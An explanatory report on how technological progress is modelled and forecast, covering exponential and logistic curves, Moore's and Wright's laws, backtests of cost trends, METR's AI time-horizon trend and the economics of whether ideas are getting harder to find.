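# Is technological progress exponential growth or a sequence of discoveries of unknown difficulty?

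## What are the competing models, and what do they measure?

Technological forecasters estimate how good a technology will be at some future date, or when a technology that does not yet exist will arrive. They use two main models of progress. In one, a technology has a measurable level, such as the number of transistors on a chip, that rises by a steady percentage each year. In the other, progress is a series of separate discoveries. Each takes an amount of work that nobody knows beforehand, and the supply of discoveries may run out. The choice of model matters most for a transformative technology, one that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Most forecasts of transformative technology now concern artificial intelligence (AI), but the models come from economics, statistics and the history of science, and researchers have also applied them to crops, drugs and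 astronomy.

### Three curves

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period. If A₀ is the level at the start, g the growth rate and t the time in years, then

A(t) = A₀ e^(gt)

and the level doubles every (ln 2)/g years, however high it already is. The standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which corresponds to a g of about 35% a year. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price thought this the normal way for science to grow. As *Big and Small* (2010) recounts, his examples included the discovery of chemical elements and the founding of universities in Europe. Price also saw that such growth must eventually meet a ceiling. A field that reaches one may become chaotic, it may die out, or it may reorganise around a new technology and begin another period of exponential growth.

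The logistic curve builds the ceiling in. It is S-shaped: it starts out exponential, slows, and levels off.

D(t) = K / (1 + C e^(−rt))

Here K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and C sets how far below the ceiling the curve begins. A logistic curve is very close to an exponential at first. The percentage by which it falls below that exponential exactly equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached, so it is 1% lower at 1% of the ceiling and 50% lower at half the ceiling.

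Logistic curves fit the historical counts of known mammal species, chemical elements and minor planets fairly well. But the usual derivation of the curve concerns animal populations running short of resources, and Vempaty, Varshney and Varshney (2017), in *A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery*, object that this has no bearing on discovery. They start instead from what this report calls the stock of latent discoveries: the discoveries that researchers could make in a field and have not made yet. Suppose a field holds M discoveries in all, and each search turns up one of them at random, with equal chances, whether or not somebody has found it before. Starting from nothing, the expected number of discoveries after T searches is

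N(T) = M [1 − (1 − 1/M)^T]

With M = 100, the first hundred searches yield about 63 discoveries and the next hundred only about 23. If M is enormous, nearly every search finds something new, so the number of discoveries nearly equals the number of searches. The same formula therefore covers both a finite stock and a practically unlimited one.

Vempaty and his co-authors correctly note that their result matches the logistic curve when C is small, but a small C means that the curve begins near its ceiling. The random-search curve rises fastest at the first search and has no exponential beginning, so something else must explain the acceleration in the historical counts. An obvious candidate is growth in the number of searchers, since T is the number of searches, while the other two formulas measure time in years.

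### Time and research effort

Research effort is the researchers, money, experiments or computing that go into discovery in a given period, adjusted for quality where the data allow. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures it by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Clancy gives an example in a review for the OECD with the same title. An industry that spends $20 million on research when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million when a scientist earns $80,000, makes the same effort both times, equivalent to 1,000 scientists. Research productivity is the growth rate of the technology divided by this effort.

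A problem's difficulty is the amount of research effort it takes to solve. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, models it as a threshold D. The problem remains wholly unsolved until the effort reaches D. For some tasks, such as giving every child a laptop, planners can estimate D quite well. For an economically efficient fusion reactor, they may not know D even to within a factor of ten. Some problems can't be solved with any amount of effort.

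A trend over time combines how much effort people put in with how much that effort yields. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a roughly constant rate while resources for science grew exponentially. He inferred logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of total effort yields about the same amount of progress. Cotton-Barratt finds the same pattern in new drug approvals in the United States, which rose roughly in a straight line while budgets grew exponentially. If returns are logarithmic, a steady budget would not be enough to continue that straight line.

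Chips are harder to interpret. Density kept doubling on schedule while, by Bloom and colleagues' estimate, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. This is compatible with chipmakers needing all of that extra effort to keep up the pace, but also with the effort making little difference. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) presents a simulation in which inventors combine existing ideas by analogy. It attributes at least part of a technology's rate of improvement to how its components interact and how its design variables scale, and it treats the level of effort as unimportant.

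The models make different predictions when annual effort stops growing. Suppose total effort to date has doubled every ten years, roughly the pace for chips, and each doubling has brought five doublings of density, but the annual budget is now frozen. If effort doesn't matter, the next five doublings of density still take ten years. If returns to effort are logarithmic, they take about 14 years, because total effort now takes that long to double, and the five after that take about 29. A forecaster could not have told from the earlier trend which to expect.

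### The curve depends on the measure

Chip density has doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips more than 32 million times as dense. The same history appears as an exponential curve when plotted as density and as a straight line from 0 to 25 when plotted as the number of doublings.

This decides what counts as one unit of progress. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* entry on the work of Bloom and colleagues calls it odd to treat exponential growth as the baseline. It argues that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density is a vastly larger step than the first doubling, and so would reasonably take many more researchers. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises the level of technology by a constant percentage, and they allow that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate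 title. They chose this definition because, in standard growth models, constant percentage growth in income per person requires constant percentage growth in technology.

Costs behave like the inverse of density. If each breakthrough halves the cost of a product, the price falls from $100 to $50 to $25, so each breakthrough adds one more halving but saves fewer dollars. Cotton-Barratt uses this to connect two seemingly opposite cases: drug approvals, which add to one another, and improvements in chip manufacture, which multiply. A single law of logarithmic returns could therefore produce both a straight line in medicine and Moore's law in electronics.

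Whether productivity growth looks steady or slowing can depend on the measure. American corn yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre per year between 1980 and 2008, while agricultural research stayed roughly constant. Clancy calculates that in percentage terms, growth slowed from 1.5% a year to 1.0%, because the same increase was added to a larger yield.

Direct counts of discoveries also depend on what is counted. Rescher's straight line holds for first-rate discoveries, but the number of scientific papers published each year has grown rapidly for a century. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses patents to measure ideas. Across all US firms, patents per dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017, while research spending roughly tripled and growth in sales per worker stayed flat. Research therefore looks more productive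 when measured by patents but less productive when measured by growth in sales per worker. Patents cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, but growth is also an imperfect measure because regulation and market structure affect it.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports each model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* takes the logarithm of this number, which turns a steady doubling into a roughly straight line. Whether AI ability is growing exponentially or linearly therefore depends partly on whether a two-hour task is twice as hard as a one-hour task, which cannot be determined from the horizon data.

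### Four separate claims

People debating whether science is running out of ideas tend to conflate four claims: that progress is slowing, that each step takes more work, that the stock of possible discoveries is finite, and that the stock is nearly used up. A hypothetical mining region shows how the first three can be true while the fourth is false. The region has 100 deposits at the surface and 900 underground. One prospector needs a year to find a surface deposit and two years to find a buried one. A hundred prospectors therefore find all 100 surface deposits in the first year and 50 buried ones in the second. Annual finds have halved, the labor per find has doubled, and the stock is finite, but 850 of the 1,000 deposits remain.

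The effort needed to make the next discovery doesn't by itself show how much of the stock is gone. In the random-search model, every discovery is equally easy and the next one takes M/(M − N) searches on average, so the effort doubles when half the stock is gone. In the mining region, it doubled with only a tenth gone, because the easy finds went first.

Progress can become more expensive without slowing down. Moore's law kept its pace even as the cost of sustaining it rose greatly. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, points out that research productivity has been falling for as long as anyone can tell, including when the economy grew fastest. Progress can also slow because a funder cuts the budget, even if its cost hasn't changed.

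Astronomy is the best-studied case of a stock of discoveries that is finite but far from empty. In 1986 the astronomers Martin Harwit and Roger Hildebrand listed 43 major cosmic phenomena and used statistical sampling methods to estimate how many remained. The Christian Science Monitor's *Are there many more astronomical discoveries out there?* reports their estimate that astronomers had found between a tenth and a third of the total, which implies a total of roughly 130 to 430. *Astronomy's upper bounds*, a review by Moran (2022), reports that Harwit's later book put the total at about 100, with 60 found, and expected the search to go on for several more centuries. These totals differ by up to a factor of four, which is too much to rely on any one of them, but all of them imply that many phenomena remain to be found. Harwit and Hildebrand also gave an example of a stock that did run out,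 the Earth's major rivers, mountains and seas. Their discovery must once have seemed endless, and it is now essentially complete.

The stock of possible discoveries may not be fixed, either. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) traces ideas through 7.2 million computer science papers, counting a noun as an idea once it had appeared in at least ten abstracts two years in a row. The number of active ideas followed logistic curves. The ceiling rose after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that began the deep learning era, and again after the Transformer, the 2017 design on which today's language models are based. After each rise, the number of active ideas dropped below the new ceiling, and the drop was steeper the second time. Nouns are a loose proxy for discoveries, since a field may still make many discoveries after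 its vocabulary settles. But if a new method can raise the ceiling, an estimate of how much remains to be discovered applies only to the methods available when it was made.

### Same past, different future

The choice of model matters for forecasting because models that fit the same history almost equally well can give different forecasts. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, show this with US total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. They fitted an exponential model (constant percentage growth) and a linear model (constant increments) to data from 1947 to 1983, then projected both to 2019. Actual productivity stayed near the linear projection and fell well short of the exponential one.

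Productivity data from the earlier years could not show whether growth was linear or exponential, because the two curves were too close together. If productivity starts at 1 in 1947 and rises by 0.025 a year, the increment that Jones and colleagues report, it reaches 1.9 in 1983. An exponential curve through the same two endpoints never differs from the line by more than about 5% in between. By 2019 the line reaches 2.8 and the exponential 3.6. Jones and colleagues calculate that with growth of 2% a year and measurement noise of 1%, it would take about ten years to distinguish the two forecasts clearly, even if the initial growth rate were known exactly.

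A single discovery can also push progress far from what any of the curves predicts. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each advanced some measure further than another century of the earlier trend would have.

The same dispute exists in AI. In its main comparison, METR's 2025 study found that an exponential fitted its time horizons far better than a linear or hyperbolic curve, neither of which had a ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) disputes the exponential reading and offers another hypothesis for the same data. The horizons have kept rising since then, which is evidence against a ceiling close to early 2026 levels. But a logistic curve with a ceiling a thousand times higher than today's horizons would have produced practically the same record so far.

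## How well do exponential trends predict technology?

Because different curves can fit the same history, a good fit to past data is weak evidence about the future. Backtesting is a stricter test. A researcher picks a past date, fits the model only to earlier data, forecasts the following years, and compares the forecasts with what happened. Most backtests use unit costs, because cost records exist for many products and allow comparisons between them.

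### Moore's law and Wright's law

In its general form, Moore's law covers any technology whose cost changes by a constant percentage each year:

p(t) = p₀ e^(μt)

Here p₀ is the starting cost and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the cost is falling. Wright's law, which goes back to a 1936 paper by Theodore Wright, relates cost to experience instead of time. Each doubling of cumulative production, meaning all the units made so far, lowers the cost by the same percentage:

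p = a x^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production, a is a constant, and b sets the size of the reduction. If b is 0.32, each doubling of x cuts the cost by 20%, since 2^(−0.32) is about 0.80. The cost of Ford's Model T followed such a curve quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010).

The difference matters for policy. If producing more is what makes solar panels cheaper, a government can lower their cost by buying more of them. If cost simply falls with time, the extra purchases have no effect on it. But historical data rarely separate the two laws. Suppose cumulative production grows at a steady rate g, so that x = x₀ e^(gt). Putting this into Wright's law gives

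p = a x₀^(−b) e^(−bgt)

which is Moore's law with μ = −bg. With b at 0.32 and production growing by 30% a year, the cost falls by about 10% a year, and both laws fit the record equally well. They give different forecasts only if the growth of production changes. If it slowed to 10% a year, Wright's law would predict that the cost falls by about 3% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 10%.

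### Backtests on technology costs

In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues backtested both laws and several rival formulas. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their conclusion that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law not far behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two laws forecast by forecast and finds that when Moore's law predicted too much progress, Wright's law usually did too, by a similar amount, which explains why the results were so close. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate overall, and using it to predict the cost in a given year also requires predicting production, which removes some of that advantage.

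*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested Moore's law in more detail, using nearly the same data as Nagy and colleagues. Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The rate of cost change, μ, was −0.50 for transistors, −0.10 for solar modules and −0.02 for milk. They based their forecasts on past costs alone, without data on production or research effort, even though the research effort behind Moore's law had grown greatly.

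Farmer and Lafond made forecasts for each technology from every possible starting year, estimating μ from the previous five yearly changes and forecasting as far ahead as the record allowed. This produced 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years. They chose such a short window to get many forecasts to test. Errors shrank as the window grew to 16 years, roughly as they should if each technology's μ stays constant.

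These tests measure how predictable costs are, not whether production causes them to fall. Falling costs may instead increase production, since cheaper products sell more. Farmer and Lafond cite work by Funk and Magee on technologies that improved quickly before their production increased much, which is hard to explain if production is the only cause of improvement.

### Why errors grow with the horizon

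The usual way to fit Moore's law is to draw a straight line through the logarithm of cost and treat each year's deviation as separate noise. After an unusually expensive year, the cost should then return to the line. Farmer and Lafond instead use a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of cost,

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where the drift μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each year starts from wherever the previous one ended, so shocks are permanent. If a shortage makes solar modules 15% more expensive this year, the forecast for every later year rises by 15% as well, apart from any change in the estimate of μ.

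To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster takes the latest value of y and adds τ times the estimated drift. There are two sources of error. First, new shocks accumulate, and τ independent shocks have a combined variance of K²τ. Second, the estimated drift may be wrong. An average of m past yearly changes has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ multiplies this variance by τ². Adding the two variances and taking the square root gives

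standard deviation of the error = K √(τ + τ²/m)

Farmer and Lafond estimate yearly noise of 0.15 for solar modules. For a ten-year forecast based on 20 yearly changes, this gives a standard deviation of 0.15 × √(10 + 100/20), or about 0.58. Because y is a logarithm, that is a factor of e^0.58, about 1.8, either way. If the cost has been falling at a rate of 10% a year, the central forecast is 37% of today's cost, with a one-standard-deviation range of 21% to 66%. The factor is only about 1.2 for a one-year forecast and 2.6 for a 20-year forecast. Two thirds of the variance at ten years comes from future shocks, so most of the variance would remain even if the drift were known exactly.

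This formula assumes that shocks in successive years are independent. In the cost data, however, one year of unusually fast improvement tends to follow another. This pattern, called autocorrelation, makes errors larger because good and bad years come in runs and cancel out less. Farmer and Lafond allow for it by carrying a fraction θ of each year's new shock over into the next year. With a θ of 0.63, the predicted errors matched the observed ones well across horizons from one to 20 years. Without autocorrelation, the predicted mean squared errors were about half as large as the real ones. In the solar example, a θ of 0.63 raises the standard deviation from 0.58 to 0.78, which is a factor of 2.2 either way.

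The right value of θ is uncertain. Averaging the estimates for individual technologies gives only 0.25, which would make the factor 2.0, but most of the records are too short to estimate θ reliably.

Farmer and Lafond also tested whether the forecasts were too optimistic or too pessimistic on average, and found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few of the records are long enough to test this. They applied the method to solar module prices up to 2013. Their central forecast was that prices would keep falling by about 10% a year, but they gave about a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

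### Technologies that did not improve

These results come only from technologies that kept improving. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because the data did not show a significant fall in cost. Crude oil, refined sugar and nuclear electricity were among them, and the cost of nuclear electricity had risen. They chose which technologies to drop using each one's whole record, including the years that the backtest treats as unknown, so a forecaster early in the history of nuclear power would not have known to leave it out. For several decades, expert forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by about a factor of three.

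Some selection probably happened before this step too, because Farmer and Lafond gathered whatever cost series they could find, and products that failed early are unlikely to have left long ones.

They report that their basic results did not depend on which data they included. This makes it unlikely that a few unusual technologies produced the result, but it doesn't show how the method would have performed on failures that never entered the database. A stronger reply is that the method can also describe technologies that don't get cheaper, because a random walk doesn't have to trend downward. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, which is consistent with a random walk with zero drift. The method would have forecast a roughly flat price with wide error bars, which is reasonable. The error formula may therefore hold for a broader set of technologies, even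 though the claim that technologies generally become exponentially cheaper does not.

For a technology that doesn't exist yet, such as an economical fusion reactor, there is no cost series to extrapolate at all.

### AI time horizons

METR's time horizons allow a test of an exponential trend on current data, because METR published a growth rate in 2025 and many stronger models have come out since. In the original study, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks, which took people between one second and 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and ran 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. For each model they then fitted a curve,

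P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. Horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter but doubled about as fast. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend and projected that between mid-2028 and mid-2031 the horizon would reach one month of human work.

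Progress has been faster than that trend. OpenAI's o3 was already above the line, and *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. This is well below the original confidence interval, which allowed for the particular tasks and test runs but not for a change in the growth rate. The horizon grows 3.4-fold in a year at the original rate and tenfold at the new rate, so the two forecasts differ by a factor of about nine after two years.

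In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports forecasting a median of 24 hours to allow for possible acceleration. By early March, METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. By November, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models were finishing tasks in METR's updated set that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. Cotra had put 40 hours at about the 80th percentile of the forecast. METR had added much longer tasks by then, so the comparison is inexact, but the long-run trend appears to have been too low, and Cotra's median probably was too.

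A steepening trend is evidence against both a slowdown and exponential growth at a constant rate. It doesn't show that growth will keep accelerating, because a single switch from a slower rate to a faster one would look the same so far. Farmer and Lafond cite studies that found a similar pattern in computing, with faster-than-exponential improvement over long periods. They suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over spans of about 50 years or less.

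A random walk with large shocks could also produce such a change while its drift stayed the same. In the cost data, technologies that improved faster had larger shocks, with K equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement. The original METR trend corresponds to a rate of 1.22 a year. If the same relation held for time horizons, K would be about 0.95, and a year of growth at the new rate would be slightly more than one standard deviation above the old trend. This use of the cost data is speculative, and even the fastest technology in the data, DNA sequencing, improved at a rate of only 0.84. But it suggests that a forecaster should have put wide error bars around METR's trend from the start.

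Measurement problems affect the level of the horizons more than their growth rate. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) described a modelling mistake whose correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend with the uncertainty in human times included. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the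 data to check. Their times would then make long tasks look too short, and the true trend would be steeper.

Equal percentage increases in task length don't always bring equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rises from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This unevenness can't explain the recent steepening, since the leading models had passed 30 minutes by the time of o3.

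The faster trend may not extend to all kinds of work. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. It found none on a fourth, WeirdML V2, although that series has only about a year of data from before the change in training methods. According to Faisal, METR's November report also included a few tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design AI evaluations for METR to use, and METR's staff considered none of the results good enough. Models had still improved on this task over the past year, but there are too few such tasks to estimate a growth rate.

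Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data on its internal work, and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Part of this gap may depend on whose working time is used to measure the tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems, and that AI performance was in line with the contractors' times. If the companies measure tasks by the time their own experienced staff would need, their horizons will be much shorter for the same AI ability.

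That would not explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Kwa and colleagues had found similar growth on tidier and messier tasks, but only within METR's task set. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish a separate trend, especially since a typical run of good or bad luck in the cost data can last more than a year.

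## Why does steady progress take ever more research?

Farmer and Lafond extrapolated costs without any data on research effort. Anyone who forecasts this way implicitly assumes that effort will keep growing as it did in the past. To predict what happens if it grows faster, more slowly or not at all, a forecaster needs an equation linking effort to progress. Growth economists call this equation the idea production function, and much of the debate over whether ideas are getting harder to find concerns one exponent in it.

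### The idea production function

The economist Paul Romer published an influential version in 1990. Ideas differ from machines and land because any number of people can use the same idea at once, so researchers can build on everything that others have found. If A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant, Romer's equation is

dA/dt = α S A

Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of αS. A fixed number of researchers would then keep technology growing exponentially forever, and doubling their number would double the growth rate. *Draft for comment*, an essay written for The Roots of Progress, says that Romer chose this form largely for convenience and called exponential growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model". Romer saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing, but considered this an empirical question.

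In 1995 Charles Jones pointed out that the data did not fit. The number of scientists and engineers doing research and development in the United States had grown from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987. On Romer's equation, growth of 2% a year should have become growth of about 10% a year, and nothing of the kind had happened. Jones therefore let the effect of existing technology vary. In the notation that Bloom and colleagues later used, with a second exponent for effort, the equation becomes

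dA/dt = α S^λ A^(1−β)

The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the rate of discovery. If λ is 0.75, doubling effort raises the rate by only 68%, because some researchers repeat what others are doing.

The exponent β describes how the technology people already have affects the next advance. Dividing by A again shows its role:

growth rate of A = α S^λ A^(−β)

In Romer's case, β is zero, so A drops out of the right-hand side. If β is below zero, each advance makes further percentage growth easier, so growth accelerates even with a fixed number of researchers. If β is above zero, each advance makes further percentage growth harder. Jones argued that the data supported this last case.

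When β is positive, technology can still grow at a steady rate, but only if effort grows too. For the growth rate to stay constant, S^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. The growth rate of a power is the exponent times the growth rate of the base, so λ times the growth rate of S must equal β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of S

The return to research, λ/β, is the percentage by which technology eventually rises when effort rises by 1%. With a return of one third, effort has to grow by 6% a year to sustain technology growth of 2%. Technology growth also tends to return to its steady rate. If technology grows faster than this for a while, A^β grows faster than S^λ, and technology growth slows.

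Economists have proposed several reasons why β might be positive. One is that research resembles a search in which a find counts only if it beats the best so far, which becomes less likely as the best improves. Another is that researchers have more to learn before they reach the frontier. Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that inventors' age at first invention and the size of their teams both rise as knowledge grows. Neither explanation shows that β has to be positive, since tools improve as well. The blog Nintil points out that physicists at CERN have computers and materials that the Curies lacked, and says it has no good explanation of why projects should get harder faster than the tools for them improve.

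### Progress with constant effort

Suppose that λ is 1 and a country keeps its research effort fixed. The equation is then dA/dt = αS A^(1−β), with S constant. Multiplying both sides by A^(β−1) turns the left side into the derivative of A^β/β, so A^β rises in a straight line. If A₀ is the starting level and g₀ the starting growth rate, the solution is

A(t) = A₀ (1 + β g₀ t)^(1/β)

If β is positive, technology therefore grows as a power of time. Its growth rate, g₀/(1 + β g₀ t), keeps falling but never reaches zero, and A eventually exceeds any given level. Each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before.

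| β | Technology at constant effort | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Accelerates | 0.71 times |
| 0 | Grows exponentially | The same |
| 0.2 | Percentage growth slows, yearly gains get larger | 1.15 times |
| 1 | Rises in a straight line | 2 times |
| 3 | Yearly gains get smaller | 8 times |

If β is 3 and growth starts at 2% a year, the growth rate falls to 1% after about 17 years. The first doubling takes about 117 years, compared with 35 under exponential growth, and the second takes more than 900 years. If β is −0.5 and growth starts at the same rate, the formula reaches infinity after 100 years, so it must fail before then.

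The same calculation works when effort varies, if total effort to date replaces effort multiplied by time. Once enough research has accumulated, each doubling of total effort brings 1/β doublings of technology. If progress is counted in doublings, these are the logarithmic returns that Rescher inferred. A positive β and logarithmic returns are therefore nearly equivalent, at least when λ is 1.

A one-off increase in research effort permanently raises the level of technology but only temporarily speeds up its growth. If the return to research is one third, permanently doubling the share of workers who do research eventually puts technology 26% above its old path. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) derives the same pattern in a model that also includes physical capital. In that model, a more efficient research sector raises the level of output,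 while population growth and the exponents of the production function determine long-run growth.

Le Van and colleagues also find a case in which growth doesn't settle down. In their model, knowledge can become obsolete. If existing knowledge makes discovery hard enough, new ideas may fail to replace the obsolete ones, and the stock of knowledge shrinks. Discovery then becomes easier and the stock overshoots again, so the economy alternates between high and low innovation. They present the parameter values behind their more complex cycles as a stress test of the theory, so the result shows only that such cycles are possible.

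### Measuring the decline

Bloom and colleagues tested whether β is positive in practice. When λ is 1, research productivity equals αA^(−β), so it should stay constant if Romer was right and fall if Jones was. Chip density grew steadily while research effort rose 18-fold, so productivity fell 18-fold. Effort grew 6.7% a year over 43 years, and dividing this by density's annual growth rate of 35% gives a β of about 0.2. The return to research is then about 5, so 1% more effort eventually brings about 5% more transistors per chip. Some of the fall in productivity could reflect duplicated work. If λ were 0.75, productivity adjusted for duplication would have fallen about ninefold.

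Nintil rechecked this case because one company, Intel, dominated the spending data. Intel raised its research budget 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while its rival AMD, which has TSMC make its chips, raised its budget only 2.4-fold. This suggested that Intel might have become less efficient while the problem stayed equally hard. So Nintil counted only TSMC and the firms that supply chipmaking equipment. This also excludes most research on chip design, which often has other goals, such as saving power. The combined spending of the remaining firms rose about 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, or eightfold after dividing by the wages of skilled workers. An eightfold rise in 20 years is about 10% a year, which would make β about 0.3. The size of the decline in research productivity depends on which firms are counted, but none of the choices Nintil considered makes productivity constant.

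The results for crops are less uniform. According to *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, from the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, research on breeding and engineering better corn and soybeans rose more than 20-fold, or sixfold if one includes research on fertilisers and pesticides, but yields grew no faster. For cotton and wheat, however, research effort and yield growth both stayed roughly constant over long periods, as Romer's equation predicts.

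For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by the number of clinical trials and journal articles on each disease, and results by the years of life saved. The years saved per trial or article held steady or rose in some periods before 1990, but over the whole record they fell by factors between 1.2 and 25.3 for heart disease and various cancers.

Bloom and colleagues also studied publicly traded firms, in case the technologies in their case studies were unusual. They used growth in sales, employment, market value and revenue per worker as rough measures of innovation. Growth per unit of research effort fell between decades at most firms, though it rose at some. Many things besides research affect a firm's sales, so this evidence is weak on its own, but it covers far more of the economy than the case studies.

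US data going back to the 1930s show that research has become less productive across the whole economy, so new technologies have not made up for the growing difficulty of improving existing ones. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the country has to increase its research effort by 5.3% a year, doubling it every 13 years, to keep growth constant. Productivity grows by a little under 2% a year, so β is about 3 and the return to research is about one third.

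This return is much lower than the one for chips, but the two use different units. For example, if a chip's benefit to its users rose only with the cube root of its density, the benefit would have grown by about 12% a year, and β for chips would be nearly 0.6.

Researchers have found similar declines elsewhere. What's New Under the Sun reviews work by Boeing and Hünermund (2020), who applied the firm-level method to Germany and China. They found a decline in Germany about as large as the American one, and a much larger one in China. Miyagawa and Ishikawa (2019) found falling productivity in manufacturing in all five countries they studied between 1996 and 2015. Their results for information services were mixed, with an improvement in Germany. The overall decline across Japanese industries was not statistically significant. In machine learning, Besiroglu (2020) measured effort by the number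 of people publishing papers. That number rose about tenfold in computer vision, but there was no visible acceleration across 56 measures of progress.

Research effort has grown faster than the population because a rising share of people do research, and that share can't rise for ever. If effort grew only as fast as a population growing by 1% a year, a return of one third would imply technology growth of about 0.33% a year. This large slowdown would happen even if β stayed the same and there were no sudden shortage of ideas. It would not happen if effort came from another source, such as AI systems doing research.

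### What counts as an idea?

The 18-fold decline in research productivity for chips depends on measuring progress in percentages. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, instead calculate productivity as if each idea added a fixed number of transistors. Chips gained transistors about 1.2 million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, while research effort rose 18-fold, so by this measure research productivity rose 64,000-fold.

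Both calculations are correct, as the idea production function shows. With β at 0.2, the number of transistors that a unit of effort adds is proportional to A^0.8, which rises as A grows, while the percentage it adds is proportional to A^(−0.2), which falls. For any β between 0 and 1, ideas become easier to find when measured by transistors added and harder to find when measured by percentage growth. The forecast is the same under either measure, because the equation gives the same density for the same effort.

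For the whole economy, measuring progress in absolute terms instead of percentages would not reverse the result. With β at about 3, a unit of research effort adds less than before by either measure.

A more damaging criticism is that Bloom and colleagues changed units between case studies. They measured chips and crops in percentages, but medicine in years of life saved, because life expectancy had tended to rise in a straight line. Yet crop yields had also risen in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues show that the productivity of medical research fell 1.9-fold if gains are measured as percentage growth in life expectancy, but rose 1.2-fold if life expectancy is proportional to the logarithm of the number of ideas, so that each further year takes more ideas than the last.

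They also identify a circularity. If a researcher picks a unit that makes past progress look constant, measured productivity is simply the inverse of research effort, so it falls whenever effort rises. The sizes of the declines therefore can't be compared across fields, and the case studies can't show that ideas in the everyday sense have become scarcer. They do show that each field now needs more research to sustain its usual rate of progress, whatever unit is used to measure that rate. What's New Under the Sun offers this as its simplest reply, since people plan around computers that keep getting faster and harvests that keep growing by a few bushels. Forecasters also need to know about this growing need for research before they extend a trend.

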